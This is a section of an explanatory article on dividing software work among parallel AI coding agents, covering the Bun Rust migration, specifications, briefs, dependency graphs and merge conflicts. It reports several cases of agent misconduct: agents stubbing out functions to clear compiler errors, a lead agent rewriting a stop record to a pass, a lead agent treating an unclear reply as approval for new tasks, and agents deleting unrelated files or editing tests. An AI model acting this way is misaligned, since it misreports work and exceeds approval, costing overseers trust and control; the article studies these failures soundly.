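A migration moves an existing program to another language or set of tools. The original program already works, so it can serve as a reference, as GCC did for the compiler. Anthropic's guide to such projects explains that they suit parallel agents because thousands of files can each be a unit, the old code serves as the specification, and an existing test suite can check the result. Each compiler error or failed test then becomes a new task.

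The largest example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how agents translated its 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. About 64 agents worked at once at the peak, and the translation cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model that did the work.

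Preparation before the translation did much to make the work divisible. Sumner decided to keep the old program's structure, so the interfaces between files were mostly settled. A three-hour discussion with the model produced a written guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Other agents went through the data structures and worked out when the program could safely free each piece of memory. Rust's compiler checks this timing, which Zig code leaves implicit. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the new version, two looked for faults, and a fourth corrected them.

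The agents still shared a repository. About two minutes in, one ran a Git command that sets aside unfinished changes, another restored such changes, and a third discarded all uncommitted changes. Sumner banned these commands. There wasn't enough disk space to give every agent a worktree, so groups of 16 shared four worktrees. Agents also couldn't run the slow Rust compiler themselves. A script ran it once for each package, and the agents divided up the errors.

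None of the translated code worked at first. The old program compiled as a single piece, but Sumner wanted about 100 packages, and Rust doesn't allow packages to depend on each other in a circle. Agents first had to work out where the code causing circular dependencies belonged. Fixing that revealed about 16,000 compiler errors, which 64 agents could divide among themselves because each error belonged to a particular file. Some agents got rid of errors by replacing functions with empty ones, which the compiler accepted, so Sumner had to tighten the instructions for the reviewing agents.

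Gergely says in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the translation itself took about two of the 11 days. Most of the remaining time went on making the pieces compile and pass the tests together. Bun's test suite makes more than a million checks. It is written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, so the same tests could be run on both the old and new programs. Gergely thinks a similar project needs a test suite this strong and a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, as well as a willingness to spend a lot without knowing whether it will work.

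The tests all passed before the merge, but users and developers have since found 19 faults that the old version didn't have. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked a result also added a file to a list. Zig runs such a line in every build, but Rust leaves its equivalent out of the version that users get, so that version never added the file. Sumner's team has fixed all 19 faults, and the first stable version in Rust came out on 17 September (Willison, 2026).

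A migration can also go ahead without a ready-made test suite. Anthropic's guide describes how Mike Krieger moved a Python program to 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. Krieger ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and treated any difference as a bug. The agents translated the whole program three times, and Krieger used the first two results to improve the rules before throwing them away.

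Anthropic picked these two examples from ten migrations by its own staff, so they may make the work look easier than it is. In *SWE Refactor Bench* (2026), agents scored 31.4 on moving a repository to different build tools and 5.6 on rewriting it in another language. In 252 runs, they completed the migration but broke the program's behaviour. Another 88 runs passed both a migration check and a fixed set of behavioural tests, but six other agents then found differences from the original in 60 of them. Old code makes a good specification, but tests that cover only part of its behaviour miss many wrong translations.

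A migration can also be done gradually. *From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026) describes a migration of iodine, a network program with about 12,500 lines of C. The migration starts from a Rust version that behaves like the original but still resembles C. Agents then replace one part at a time, and the program has to compile and pass its tests before the next replacement. This prevents some parallel work but checks the whole program after every step. Sumner rejected a gradual rewrite of Bun because it would have required temporary code to connect the old and new parts.

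### Features, tests, research and small fixes

Separate commands and libraries divide well if the core they depend on already exists. The separate modules in NL2Repo, for example, gave teams of agents their early lead over single agents. In the Bun project, once the program compiled, agents sorted its crashes by command, so one agent could fix the command for running tests while another fixed the command for bundling files.

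Writing tests should also divide well, because a new test rarely changes the program, and someone can check it without waiting for other tests. Anthropic recommends running a migration's tests first on the original program, where they should pass, and then on a deliberately broken copy, where they should fail. After the migration, Bun's team set up automatic tests that feed unusual inputs to its parsers, the parts of the program that each read one file format. The tests have run 100 billion times and led to about 15 proposed fixes. Both are practitioners' accounts, and neither compares a team of test writers with a single agent.

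Running tests in parallel is harder because they may share a machine. Some of Bun's tests use up all the network connections, write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes. Sumner's machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times, even after the team limited how much memory and processing power the tests could use.

Willison found four kinds of work that an agent can do alongside a programmer's main task. Two of these are research, such as building a quick prototype to find out whether two libraries work together, and explaining existing code, such as listing every place where a program reads its login cookies. Neither produces code that anyone needs to merge. Willison also passes on Josh Bleecher Snyder's suggestion to give an agent a difficult change, with no intention of keeping the result, to see which files it edits and where it runs into trouble.

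Small maintenance jobs do change the program, but the stakes are low. Willison's example is fixing a warning that the code uses an outdated function, which an agent can do while the programmer works on something else. Programmers can also delegate larger changes this way if they have already chosen the approach and written a detailed specification. The reviewer then mostly has to check that the agent followed the specification, whereas with an unexpected change the reviewer must first work out what it is for and whether the project needs it.

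### Where splitting makes things worse

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team, in which members worked independently, reported to a lead, debated with each other, or reported to a lead and also had some direct discussion. The study tested 180 configurations on four benchmarks, each pairing one of nine models with one of the five arrangements. It tested 80 more on two benchmarks of programming and command-line work. Single agents and teams had the same total budget.

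| Type of task | Success alone | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Web research | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Fixing reported software issues | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read a company's official filings while another searched the news, and a lead combined what they found. The crafting tasks could not be usefully split this way. A lone agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients into place and crafted the item. A team with a lead assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary, since looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can see the inventory, but the messages about them used up the budget.

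Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between the financial and crafting results to the order of the steps, because each crafting step depends on the result of the previous one. Difficulty doesn't explain the difference, since their complexity scores for the two tasks are almost the same, 0.41 for the financial task and 0.42 for the crafting task.

They also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide at best, since some teams beat the single agent on office tasks, where it succeeded 63% of the time. The statistical term behind the threshold also stopped being significant once the researchers allowed for similarities between results on the same benchmark. Lyu and colleagues saw small gains from teams even where the single agent succeeded well over 45% of the time,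 but their teams spent about three times as much.

Kim and colleagues' study used budgets averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, far less than agents use when they run for hours, and its best models were from 2025. A larger budget would leave more room for messages between agents, but the steps for crafting an item would still have to happen in the same order.

Debugging a single fault often has the same problem, because the result of one experiment determines which experiment to try next. The closest evidence is the software issues in the table, where no type of team beat the lone agent, though the teams' small losses may be noise because there were only 20 issues per configuration. Agents can divide the search for a fault when a tool like GCC lets them rule out parts of the program separately, but once they have found it, sixteen agents still can't usefully write one fix together.

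Architecture is hard to divide because the other units depend on it. Several agents can propose designs or look for weaknesses in one, but the agents building those units need a single design. Even Bun's migration, which kept most of the old design, had to pause for a decision about which package each piece of code belonged to before 64 agents could work on the errors.

Changes to shared state are similarly risky because every unit that uses the data may rely on the old behaviour. It is safer to make such a change first, test it, and then start the dependent units from the new version. In the shop, the upload would have to wait for the cache, but the five exporters could start immediately.

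## How does a person specify, divide and merge the work?

Suppose the shop has merged its price cache and now wants a full import feature. Staff will choose a supplier's file on an admin page, and the program will either save the new prices or list the lines that need correcting. One agent could start from that description, but several agents need more preparation because each will see only part of the feature.

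### The specification and its tests

A specification has to describe behaviour that someone can check. For example, an agent can turn "if any line has a negative price, the import changes no prices and lists the bad lines" directly into a test, but "imports should be reliable" is too vague to test.

Vague criteria are common. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, analysed the logs of nine pieces of their own work with Claude Code, four of them software and the rest books or research documents. A reviewing agent checked each specification and task list against a fixed list of defects. In every case where its reports survive, it reported at least one defect in the first version of the specification that was serious enough to block the work. The most frequent were technical claims without evidence and acceptance criteria that depend on opinion. The reviewer was an AI model,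 though, and nobody established how many of these defects were real.

The cases people forget are mostly unusual inputs. *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate specification stage on all 200 ProgramBench tasks. One agent explored the reference program and wrote down how the program behaved before another agent wrote any code. The first agent tried inputs at the limits of what the program accepts, triggered errors on purpose and combined options. For the shop, that would mean asking what happens when a file is empty or lists the same tea twice at different prices.

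The extra specification stage raised test pass rates by 6.9% to 21.3% across four models. A written specification can prevent omissions. In one run without it, an agent rebuilding gomplate, a program that fills in text templates, read the complete list of function groups early on but never mentioned six of them again, and its version failed 126 tests as a result. However, the specification agent could take up to 1,000 additional turns, so some of the gain may come from the extra work. The four models were also older than the ones for which Lyu and colleagues found that an instruction to explore first made little difference.

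An agent can draft the acceptance tests too, but a person should at least approve them, since the tests may repeat the agent's misreading of the task. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners and examined 266 public repositories. Most interviewees who set the acceptance criteria or checked the agent's tests did not describe verification as a problem. This is only an association, but approving a page of criteria takes little effort.

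Before dividing the work, the person should write the tests for rules that cross unit boundaries. For the import, these include the test that would have caught the shop's stale price.

### Interfaces and stubs

The units of the import will pass price records to each other, so someone merges the record format into the main version before any other unit starts. Each record might hold a product code, a price in whole pence, and the line number in the supplier's file, so that an error message can point to the right line.

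Adding *stubs* also helps. A stub is a function with its final name, inputs and outputs but no working code. With a stub for the function that saves prices, agents can write code that calls the function, and the program still compiles. A stub doesn't specify what the function does, so the team also has to write that down, for example that it saves either every record or none.

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes CAID, a system that automates most of this procedure. Its lead agent, the manager, makes the repository runnable and adds stubs where the task needs them. The manager commits these changes to the main version before the other agents, called engineers, start work, so that they all start from the same code.

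### The dependency graph

The import has five units:

| Unit | Work | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| A | Record format | Nothing |
| B | File parser, which turns a supplier's file into records | A |
| C | Database writer, which saves the records | A |
| D | Admin page | C |
| E | End-to-end test, from choosing a file to seeing the new price | B and D |

These needs form a *dependency graph*, with an arrow from each unit to every unit that needs it. A unit may start only after every unit it depends on has been merged. In Geng and Neubig's notation, a unit v is ready at round t if every unit with an arrow to v is in C_t, the set of completed and merged units. Working code in another agent's worktree doesn't count until it is merged, because a new worktree starts from the main version and won't contain it.

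So the work goes in four rounds: A, then B and C together, then D, then E. If every unit takes an hour, one agent needs five hours and two agents need four. A third agent would have nothing to do, and no number of agents could finish in under four hours, because A, C, D and E must be done one after another.

Strict rounds can waste time when units differ in length. If the parser takes two hours, D can still start as soon as C is in the main version, and the import still takes four hours. It would take five hours if the scheduler waited for the whole round to finish. Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, works in such rounds, called waves. CAID's manager instead looks for a new unit each time an engineer finishes one.

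The team can also remove D's dependency on C from the graph. D needs C because the admin page calls the function that saves prices. If A included a stub of that function that returned realistic results, D could start alongside B and C, and three agents could finish in three hours. But D's agent would test against the stub, so any difference between the stub and the real function would appear only in E. This is worthwhile if the interface is simple and unlikely to change.

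A graph can omit dependencies that nobody noticed. UT Austin's slides give a mechanical test for some of them. The person lists the files each unit reads and writes, and treats two units as conflicting if either writes a file that the other reads or writes. B and C pass because both only read the record format, but they would fail if both might add a field to it. The test can't detect shared rules, such as keeping the cache up to date, so someone still has to look for those.

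### What goes into a brief

The brief is the written instruction that an agent receives for its unit. The agent can read the repository but usually knows nothing about the discussions behind the plan, and gaps in briefs cause many of the failures that occur where units meet. A brief for the database writer might look like this:

| Part of the brief | Example for unit C |
|---|---|
| Goal | Save a list of price records. If one can't be saved, save none. |
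| Files it owns | The writer module and its test file |
| Files it must not change | The record format, the checkout and the shared configuration |
| Interfaces | Takes records in A's format and saves them through the existing update function, which clears cached prices |
| How to verify | Run the writer's tests, including one that looks up a price before and after saving a new one |
| When to stop and ask | If the record format lacks a necessary field, or the update function can't save all the records together |

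CAID's manager also has to summarise the relevant parts of the repository, so that engineers don't spend time exploring it again. Under its instructions, the manager must explain what each function should do and describe any unfinished functions that the unit calls. It must not include code, which leaves the implementation to the engineer.

Stating the limits of a task can keep an agent from exceeding them. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code harmless tasks and recorded when it did things nobody had asked for, such as deleting unrelated files. It went beyond the task in 17.1% of scenarios when it wasn't told what it was allowed to do, and in none of the same scenarios when it was. According to Abdo and Brom, this pilot used 76 pairs of scenarios and GLM-4.6, so the rates may differ for newer models.

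However, agents don't always follow a long list of limits. Abdo and Brom cite ANCHOR, a benchmark that tests whether coding agents obey constraints. The best system obeyed 70.1% of individual constraints, but only 19.0% of tasks passed every scored item. So a brief should contain few limits, and software should enforce as many of them as possible.

The agent has to be able to run the verification step. In Abdo and Brom's task lists, the most common blocking defect was a check that could not run as written. In the Fortran project, the check rebuilt files that the task hadn't listed, so it looked as if the agent had gone outside its unit. The brief should also list the files that the check creates or changes.

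An agent that notices a fault outside the files assigned to it should report it and leave it alone, but then somebody has to read the reports. While revising a book, Abdo and Brom's agent noted in four tasks that the text never referred to two of the figures. The lead agent copied the note into the log each time, but nobody acted on it until the human authors found the problem themselves.

A brief also needs a limit on repeated failure. Osmani allows each agent eight attempts, makes it write down what failed before each retry, and gives the unit to a new agent after three attempts stuck on the same error. Enforcing the limit in code is safer. Abdo and Brom describe a study by Dhruv and colleagues in which loops exceeded limits that were stated only in the prompt. One ran for 67 rounds despite a limit of 30.

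### Worktrees, merging and changes of plan

B and C run at the same time, so each agent gets its own worktree. Geng and Neubig tested whether this is necessary by having agents share one workspace, with instructions to stay out of each other's files. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the shared workspace scored 56.1% on writing Python libraries, compared with 59.1% for separate worktrees and 53.1% for a lone agent. On reproducing research papers, where the agents had to invent the file structure, the shared workspace scored 55.5%, below both the lone agent's 57.2% and the 63.3% for separate worktrees.

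When an agent finishes, it runs its unit's tests and commits. UT Austin's scheduler marks the unit as complete only after merging it and rerunning the combined tests, so no dependent unit starts from broken code. The scheduler merges a whole batch before testing, but testing after each merge makes it easier to tell which change caused a failure.

Suppose B merges first and C then has a textual conflict. In CAID, the engineer whose commit caused the conflict has to resolve it. That engineer brings the latest main version into its worktree, fixes the conflict there and submits again. The main version stays usable in the meantime. The engineer's conversation still contains the reasons for its own change, but it may know little about the other agent's change, so the tests for both units should run again.

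Git can list the files that a branch changed, and a simple script can compare them with the files listed in the brief. Abdo and Brom instead had the lead agent make this comparison after each block of tasks. The agent flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six of these came from a cloud storage program, and only one came from an agent working on a task. Nobody ran the same tasks without file lists, so it isn't clear that the lists kept the agents from changing other files.

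The lead agent was less dependable. It stopped work in only four of the 11 cases. In another, it recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change the record to a pass. The change failed because the script edited the wrong row. A check that doesn't rely on a model would avoid this problem.

Plans also change during the work. If C's agent discovers that some suppliers charge in euros, the record format needs a currency field. It is better to pause B and C, add the field to A in the main version, rerun the tests and update both briefs. If C's agent added the field only in its own branch, B's parser would never fill it in.

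Such changes need explicit approval. During the book revision, the lead agent asked whether to replace a chapter's figures, took an unclear reply as consent and added four tasks to the approved plan. The reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved them. The lead agent edited the tasks and assigned them within two minutes, and the authors later had the new figures removed. Several of the undeclared changes also came from the authors' own requests in the middle of a run.

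### The size and shape of a unit

Every unit has to be briefed, merged and retested. Suppose this takes ten minutes per unit and the feature needs ten hours of agent work. Splitting the feature into ten one-hour units adds 100 minutes, while splitting it into sixty ten-minute units adds ten hours. Smaller units also create more interfaces, any of which can be wrong.

Large units are harder to check. A reviewer can read the change from a one-hour unit in one sitting, and if the unit fails, there is only an hour's work to search for the fault. The upper limit depends on what the agent usually finishes without help and what a person can review. A sensible lower limit is a piece with its own meaningful check. A function that converts "£1.20" to 120 pence has one but is so small that it may as well stay inside the parser. UT Austin's rule is that a task is ready for someone to start when its output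 and merge point have names.

CAID's manager normally assigns whole files and divides a file by function only if it contains a lot of unfinished work. It gives files in a circular dependency to the same engineer. With Python libraries, scores rose when Geng and Neubig increased the number of engineers from two to four, but fell with eight. They attribute the fall partly to units that were too small, with several engineers changing closely related code.

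Units can also follow the technical layers of a program or its features. The import's units follow the layers, since the parser, the database writer and the page are different kinds of code. Osmani's bookmark program has a similar division. Dividing by layer makes it easy to give each agent its own files, but staff can't import a single price until almost everything is done. If the record format is wrong, the team may not find out until the end.

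A slice by feature goes through every layer but implements only part of the task. The first slice could import one price from the simplest type of file, and later slices could add spreadsheets and a preview of the changes. Each slice gives staff something they can try. But the slices all change the parser and the admin page, so agents building them in parallel would often make conflicting changes.

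A workable compromise is to build the first slice on its own, which tests the interfaces early, and then divide later slices by layer where the files allow it. GitHub's Spec Kit, a free set of tools for working from specifications, uses a similar order. Its *tasks template*, as copied on Glama, groups tasks by user story (one thing a user wants to do) so that a team can build and test each story separately. According to the documentation site Mintlify, the shared foundations come before the stories, and the tasks within each story go through the layers in order.

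### How well CAID works

Geng and Neubig tested CAID with three models on two benchmarks. In Commit0-Lite, agents write Python libraries from a skeleton and visible tests. In PaperBench, they write code to reproduce a research paper's main results, and an AI model grades the code. CAID used four engineers on the libraries and two on the papers.

| Benchmark and model | Score alone | Score with CAID | Time compared with alone | Cost compared with alone |
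|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 2.3 times | 4.3 times |
| Commit0-Lite, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3% | 57.0% | 2.5 times | 2.8 times |
| Commit0-Lite, GLM 4.7 | 42.9% | 46.5% | 1.6 times | 2.9 times |
| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 63.3% | 1.2 times | 2.0 times |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5% | 36.1% | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0% | 45.4% | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |

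The paper's headline gains, 25.6 points on PaperBench and 14.7 on Commit0-Lite, came from MiniMax 2.5, which scored lowest on each benchmark when working alone. The other two models gained between 3.6 and 7.4 points. CAID never saved time, even with four engineers. The engineers work in parallel, but merging and testing still happen one after another, and the manager has to plan and assign the work.

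Geng and Neubig argue that more work by one agent wouldn't have produced the same gains. When they raised a lone agent's limit from 100 steps to 200, scores barely rose, and some fell. But the lone agent running Claude used an average of only 67 steps on PaperBench and 85 on Commit0-Lite, so many runs must have ended before the first limit. CAID used 168 and 313. A higher limit doesn't help an agent that already treats its task as finished, which fits what Lyu and colleagues saw. The comparison didn't test what a lone agent would achieve if it did as much work as the team.

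The choice of units affected the results at least as much as the number of agents. In one run on minitorch, a small machine-learning library, the manager never assigned the file that calculates derivatives, although many of the tests depend on it. The team passed 8.7% of the tests, half as many as a lone agent. In another run, the manager assigned that file to an engineer, and the team passed 34.3%. A person who looked at the dependency graph could have spotted the omission in minutes.

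More review by the manager also seemed to help. On eight of the libraries, teams scored 60.2% when the manager reviewed the code in each round and 55.1% when engineers checked only their own work. The extra review made the runs about 64% longer. This was a comparison during development, so the five-point difference is only suggestive.

### Specification-first tools

Several tools now have the procedure built in. One is Spec Kit, which GitHub released in 2025. According to GitHub's *Quick Start Guide*, a team first writes a "constitution", a set of rules for the whole project. For each feature, the person describes what the software should do and why, leaving the technology for the next stage. The agent writes a technical plan and a task list before it writes any code.

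For work with real ambiguity, GitHub recommends extra steps to clarify requirements with the person, check the quality of the requirements, and compare the specification, plan and tasks with each other. It also suggests building complex projects in phases. However, the template includes tests only if the person requests them in the specification, so someone using Spec Kit for the price import would need to do that.

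Kiro writes three files, for requirements, design and tasks. Its documentation describes a fixed sentence pattern for requirements, which makes them easier to test. Teams can start from either the requirements or the technical design, and a quicker option skips the approvals between stages.

A common objection is that people must review all this text too. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, tried Kiro on a small bug and got four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit produced so many repetitive files for a modest feature that Böckeler would rather have reviewed code. The agent still ignored some of the files. It also treated notes about existing classes as a request to write new ones, and created duplicate classes. Both tools have changed since then, and Kiro now has a separate process for bugs that records the current behaviour, the expected behaviour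 and what must stay the same.

Agarwal and colleagues found the same problem in wider use. Most of the tool users they interviewed, as opposed to the tool makers, read specifications only partly or had other agents review them, and most skipped the process for small tasks. In three of Abdo and Brom's projects, the reviewing agent used about half of its tokens rechecking documents after a report with no blocking defects, although six of those 30 repeat reviews did find a blocking defect in the revised version.

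Specifications also go out of date. If the import's specification allows 5,000 lines per file and a later change raises the limit to 10,000 in the code but not in the specification, the next agent may restore the old limit. Practitioners described this decay to Agarwal and colleagues, who also found that 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit. That figure is weaker evidence of decay than it seems, because commit counts restart when a file moves, and the most common tool in the sample moves its records of finished changes to an archive. Kiro's *best practices* tell users to update the requirements first and then regenerate the design and tasks, but someone has to remember to do this.

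Implementation detail probably makes specifications go out of date faster. Function and file names change whenever someone reorganises the code, while a rule such as "a failed import changes no prices" can stay the same for years. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of specification files contain implementation detail, even though the makers of the two most common tools advise against it. It makes sense to put such detail in the brief, which nobody needs after the merge, and keep the lasting rules in the specification.

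The measured benefit of Spec Kit so far is small. In *Spec Kit Agents*, Taghavi and Bhavani (2026) ran 32 feature requests in five repositories with MiniMax-M2.5. An AI judge gave an average of 3.46 out of 5 to agents that went straight to code and 3.51 to agents that used the full Spec Kit process. Adding automatic checks of the repository before and after each stage raised the Spec Kit average to 3.66. In the timed comparisons, going straight to code took about 14 minutes, Spec Kit took 24, and Spec Kit with the checks took 37.

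People disagreed with the judge when they compared pull requests from the two Spec Kit versions on six of the tasks, without knowing which was which. They preferred the version without the checks in 19 of 60 votes and the version with them in eight, and called the rest ties. Every plan in the experiment was approved automatically, so it didn't test whether having a person read the plan improves the result.

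Most of the practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' study found agents more reliable with specifications, but they couldn't separate the effect of the specifications from that of improvements in the models. One team reported on Reddit that working from specifications used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team couldn't prove that its code was any better.

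## What goes wrong where units meet?

The merged program could still fail even if all the agents building the shop's price import followed their briefs and passed their own tests. Most such failures happen in one of six ways.

| Type of error | Example in the shop's program | First sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Textual conflict | Two agents set different tax rates on the same line | Git stops the merge |
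| Changed interface | One agent renames the price function while another writes code that calls the old name | The program doesn't build, or crashes when it reaches the call |
| Broken unwritten rule | The upload skips the step that clears the cache | A wrong price, with no error message |
| Work nobody owned | The parser and the database writer exist, but nothing connects them | A feature is missing |
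| Mismatched assumptions about data | The parser produces prices in pounds and the writer expects pence | Wrong prices or a crash |
| Overwritten files or environments | Two agents run their tests on the same test database | Tests pass or fail for the wrong reason |

Git detects only the textual conflict. Changed interfaces, broken rules and mismatched data usually produce semantic conflicts, like the shop's stale price.

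### Textual conflicts

Agents' changes often conflict with the main version of the code. *AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) simulated merging 107,026 agent pull requests from GitHub, a site that hosts code repositories, and found textual conflicts in 27.67% of them. The rate for all ag的 pull requests is probably lower, because the dataset leaves out those that people had already merged. The conflict rate rose with the size of the change, from about 10% for pull requests that changed around two lines to nearly 30% for those that changed around 25. One contributor to the Codex repository abandoned a pull request after failing to resolve its conflict.

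Agents' pull requests also conflict with each other. In *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) took one pair of simultaneously open agent pull requests from each of 747 repositories and were able to test 716 of the pairs. Conflicts occurred in 20% of pairs from the same product, such as Codex (119 of 601), and in 42% of pairs from different products (48 of 115). In 27% of the conflicts that Git reported, one agent had changed a file that the other had deleted, and in 15% both had created the same file with different contents.

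The higher rate for mixed pairs may not mean that mixing products is risky. A follow-up, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026), compared both kinds of pair within the same 60 repositories. The rates were 28% and 43%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

The follow-up also found that in 79 of the 167 conflicting pairs, the two pull requests changed no files in common. This can happen when branches start from different versions. Suppose one agent starts on Monday and edits the file that calculates tax. Someone else then rewrites that file in the main version, and a second agent starts from that version on Friday. The second agent never edits the tax file, but its branch contains the rewrite, so the two branches conflict. When the researchers rebuilt both changes on the same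 starting version, all 48 pairs they could rebuild merged cleanly. They couldn't check how many of the 79 pairs included a branch so out of date that it would have conflicted with the main version anyway.

Comparing lists of changed files is enough to rule out a textual conflict only if the agents start from the same version. Trying the merge is more reliable, and Git took a median of only 0.02 seconds per pair.

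### Changed interfaces

*Evaluation of Version Control Merge Tools* (Schesch, Featherman and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example of a changed interface. One programmer renames a function from `mult` to `multiply`, while another adds a line that calls `mult`. The edits are on different lines, so Git merges them, and the merged program calls a function that no longer exists. In some languages the compiler reports this immediately. In Python, the program may run normally until it reaches that line.

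Schesch and colleagues expect a clean but wrong merge to take much more work to fix than a textual conflict, because Git marks the exact conflicting lines, while a programmer has to debug a wrong merge to find the cause. They didn't measure the difference, but it affects which merge tool is best. Spork, a tool that compares the structure of Java programs instead of their lines, saves the most work if a wrong merge takes no more work to fix than a reported conflict. If it takes about twice as much, Spork is worse than all but one of the other tools. The same trade-off applies to an agent that resolves textual conflicts by itself, since it may replace a visible conflict with a hidden one.

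### The price cache, line by line

A broken rule is harder to notice than a renamed function, because every call still works. This is the code from Xia and colleagues' price example, with longer variable names:

```python
# Change A: keep looked-up prices in memory
cache = {}

def get_price(item):
    if item not in cache:
        cache[item] = db[item]
    return cache[item]

def update_price(item, price):
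    db[item] = price
    cache.pop(item, None)

# Change B: set many prices at once
def bulk_update(prices):
    db.update(prices)
```

Before either change, `get_price` and `update_price` used the database, `db`, directly. With change A, `get_price` reads the database only if the price isn't in the cache, and the last line of `update_price` deletes the cached copy. Change B adds one function, which writes a list of prices to the database.

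With only change A, `update_price` is the only way to change a price, so the cache always matches the database. With only change B, there is no cache, and every lookup reads the database. After the merge, the program does this:

| Step | Price in database | Price in cache | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | None | |
| `get_price("tea")` | 100 | 100 | Returns 100 |
| `bulk_update({"tea": 80})` | 80 | 100 | |
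| `get_price("tea")` | 80 | 100 | Returns 100 instead of 80 |

In the last step, `get_price` finds the price of tea in the cache and never looks at the database. A short fix could make `bulk_update` delete the cached copy of each price it changes. But the program gives no error message, so someone has to notice the wrong price.

The coupling breaks that Lyu and colleagues traced happened for a similar reason. Nobody had written down which inputs the shared code had to accept.

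### How often do clean merges fail?

Xia and colleagues built STALE, a benchmark for these failures. They run the same tests on the program with change A, with change B, and with both, and measure interference as the number of tests that pass with each change alone but fail with both. They merge the exact changes they tested alone, so differences between an agent's attempts can't affect the result.

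The first search for interference covered the history of Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites. It found 417 pairs of accepted pull requests that edited at least one file in common, merged cleanly and could start from the same version of Django. A coding model then wrote its own version of each change in a pair without seeing the other. Only one of the 834 runs showed interference, in a single test.

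The researchers had found far more interference with an earlier version of the grading. That version ran only a task's own tests on each separate change, but ran both tasks' tests on the merged program. If change B by itself broke one of A's tests, the failure appeared only after the merge and looked like interference. Some agents had also edited the test files. When the researchers discarded those edits and ran all the tests every time, nearly all the interference disappeared.

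The corrected measure may miss real conflicts, though. Each pull request's hidden tests fail until that pull request's change is made. In the shop, a test that uploads prices can't pass with only the cache in place, because the upload function doesn't exist yet. Taken literally, the definition excludes this test, even though it is the one that catches the stale price. The count may therefore be low partly because the measure can't detect such conflicts. The versions written by Django's own developers also merged without failing any hidden tests, which is some separate evidence that the pairs were compatible.

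The researchers then constructed tasks that were likely to cause conflicts. They chose 12 small functions from Django and wrote scripts to change each one in three ways: by renaming it, adding a required input, or wrapping its result in another object. Meanwhile, GPT-5.5 had to write a new function that used the old one. In one task, the script renamed `phone2numeric`, which turns the letters in a phone number into digits. The agent's new function removed spaces and hyphens, then called `phone2numeric`. The new function passed its tests alone and merged cleanly, but the merged program crashed because the name `phone2numeric` no longer existed. The agent attempted each of the 36 tasks three times, and this kind of failure occurred in 105 of the 108 runs.

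A short message about the other change prevented most of these failures. When the researchers told the agent what the script had changed, 89 of the 108 runs (82%) succeeded, including all 36 in which the script had wrapped the result. When the script had added a required input, the agent sometimes edited the old function itself and caused a textual conflict.

The researchers generated the messages from finished changes, so every message was complete and accurate. An agent halfway through its work might not be able to predict what it will change. The 82% also applies only to changed interfaces. In the shop, the agent that wrote the cache would have to recognise that its new rule mattered to code that didn't exist yet.

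Neither the 1 in 834 nor the 105 in 108 is an estimate of how often parallel agents interfere in everyday work. Django's developers had reviewed the historical pull requests and may already have removed any conflicts, and the selection left out pairs that didn't merge cleanly. In the constructed tasks, one change always broke an interface that the other had to use. A realistic estimate would need records of agents' parallel work from before anyone reviewed or repaired the code.

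Agents also miss conflicts when looking for them is their main job. For *BulkPR-Bench*, Xiong, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 581 pull requests for 18 real repositories. Some of the pull requests conflicted with or depended on each other, and agents had to decide which to merge and in what order. In 226 of 324 runs, they merged a combination that passed the visible tests but was unsafe. The researchers created these conflicts deliberately, so this isn't the rate to expect in everyday work either.

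The best figures from ordinary work come from human teams. Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2011), in *Proactive Detection of Collaboration Conflicts*, repeated 3,562 merges from nine open-source projects, and 16% had textual conflicts. Three of the projects had test suites that the researchers could run:

| Result of merging | Number of merges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Textual conflict | 266 | 16% |
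| Merged cleanly but didn't build | 24 | 1% |
| Built but failed its tests | 109 | 6% |
| Passed its tests | 1,295 | 76% |

Git merged 1,428 of these cleanly, but 133 of those merges, or about 9%, failed to build or failed their tests. The paper gives this rate as 33%, but by its own counts, 33% is the share of failed clean merges among all 399 conflicts, including those Git reported.

The 9% is only a rough guide to what agents would do. Build or test failures occurred in 4% of merges in Git's own development and 31% in the development of the programming language Perl. Brun and colleagues also counted a merge as failed whenever the combined code failed its tests, even if one branch was already failing. Xia and colleagues had to correct a similar error. On the other hand, tests miss some conflicts, which lowers the count.

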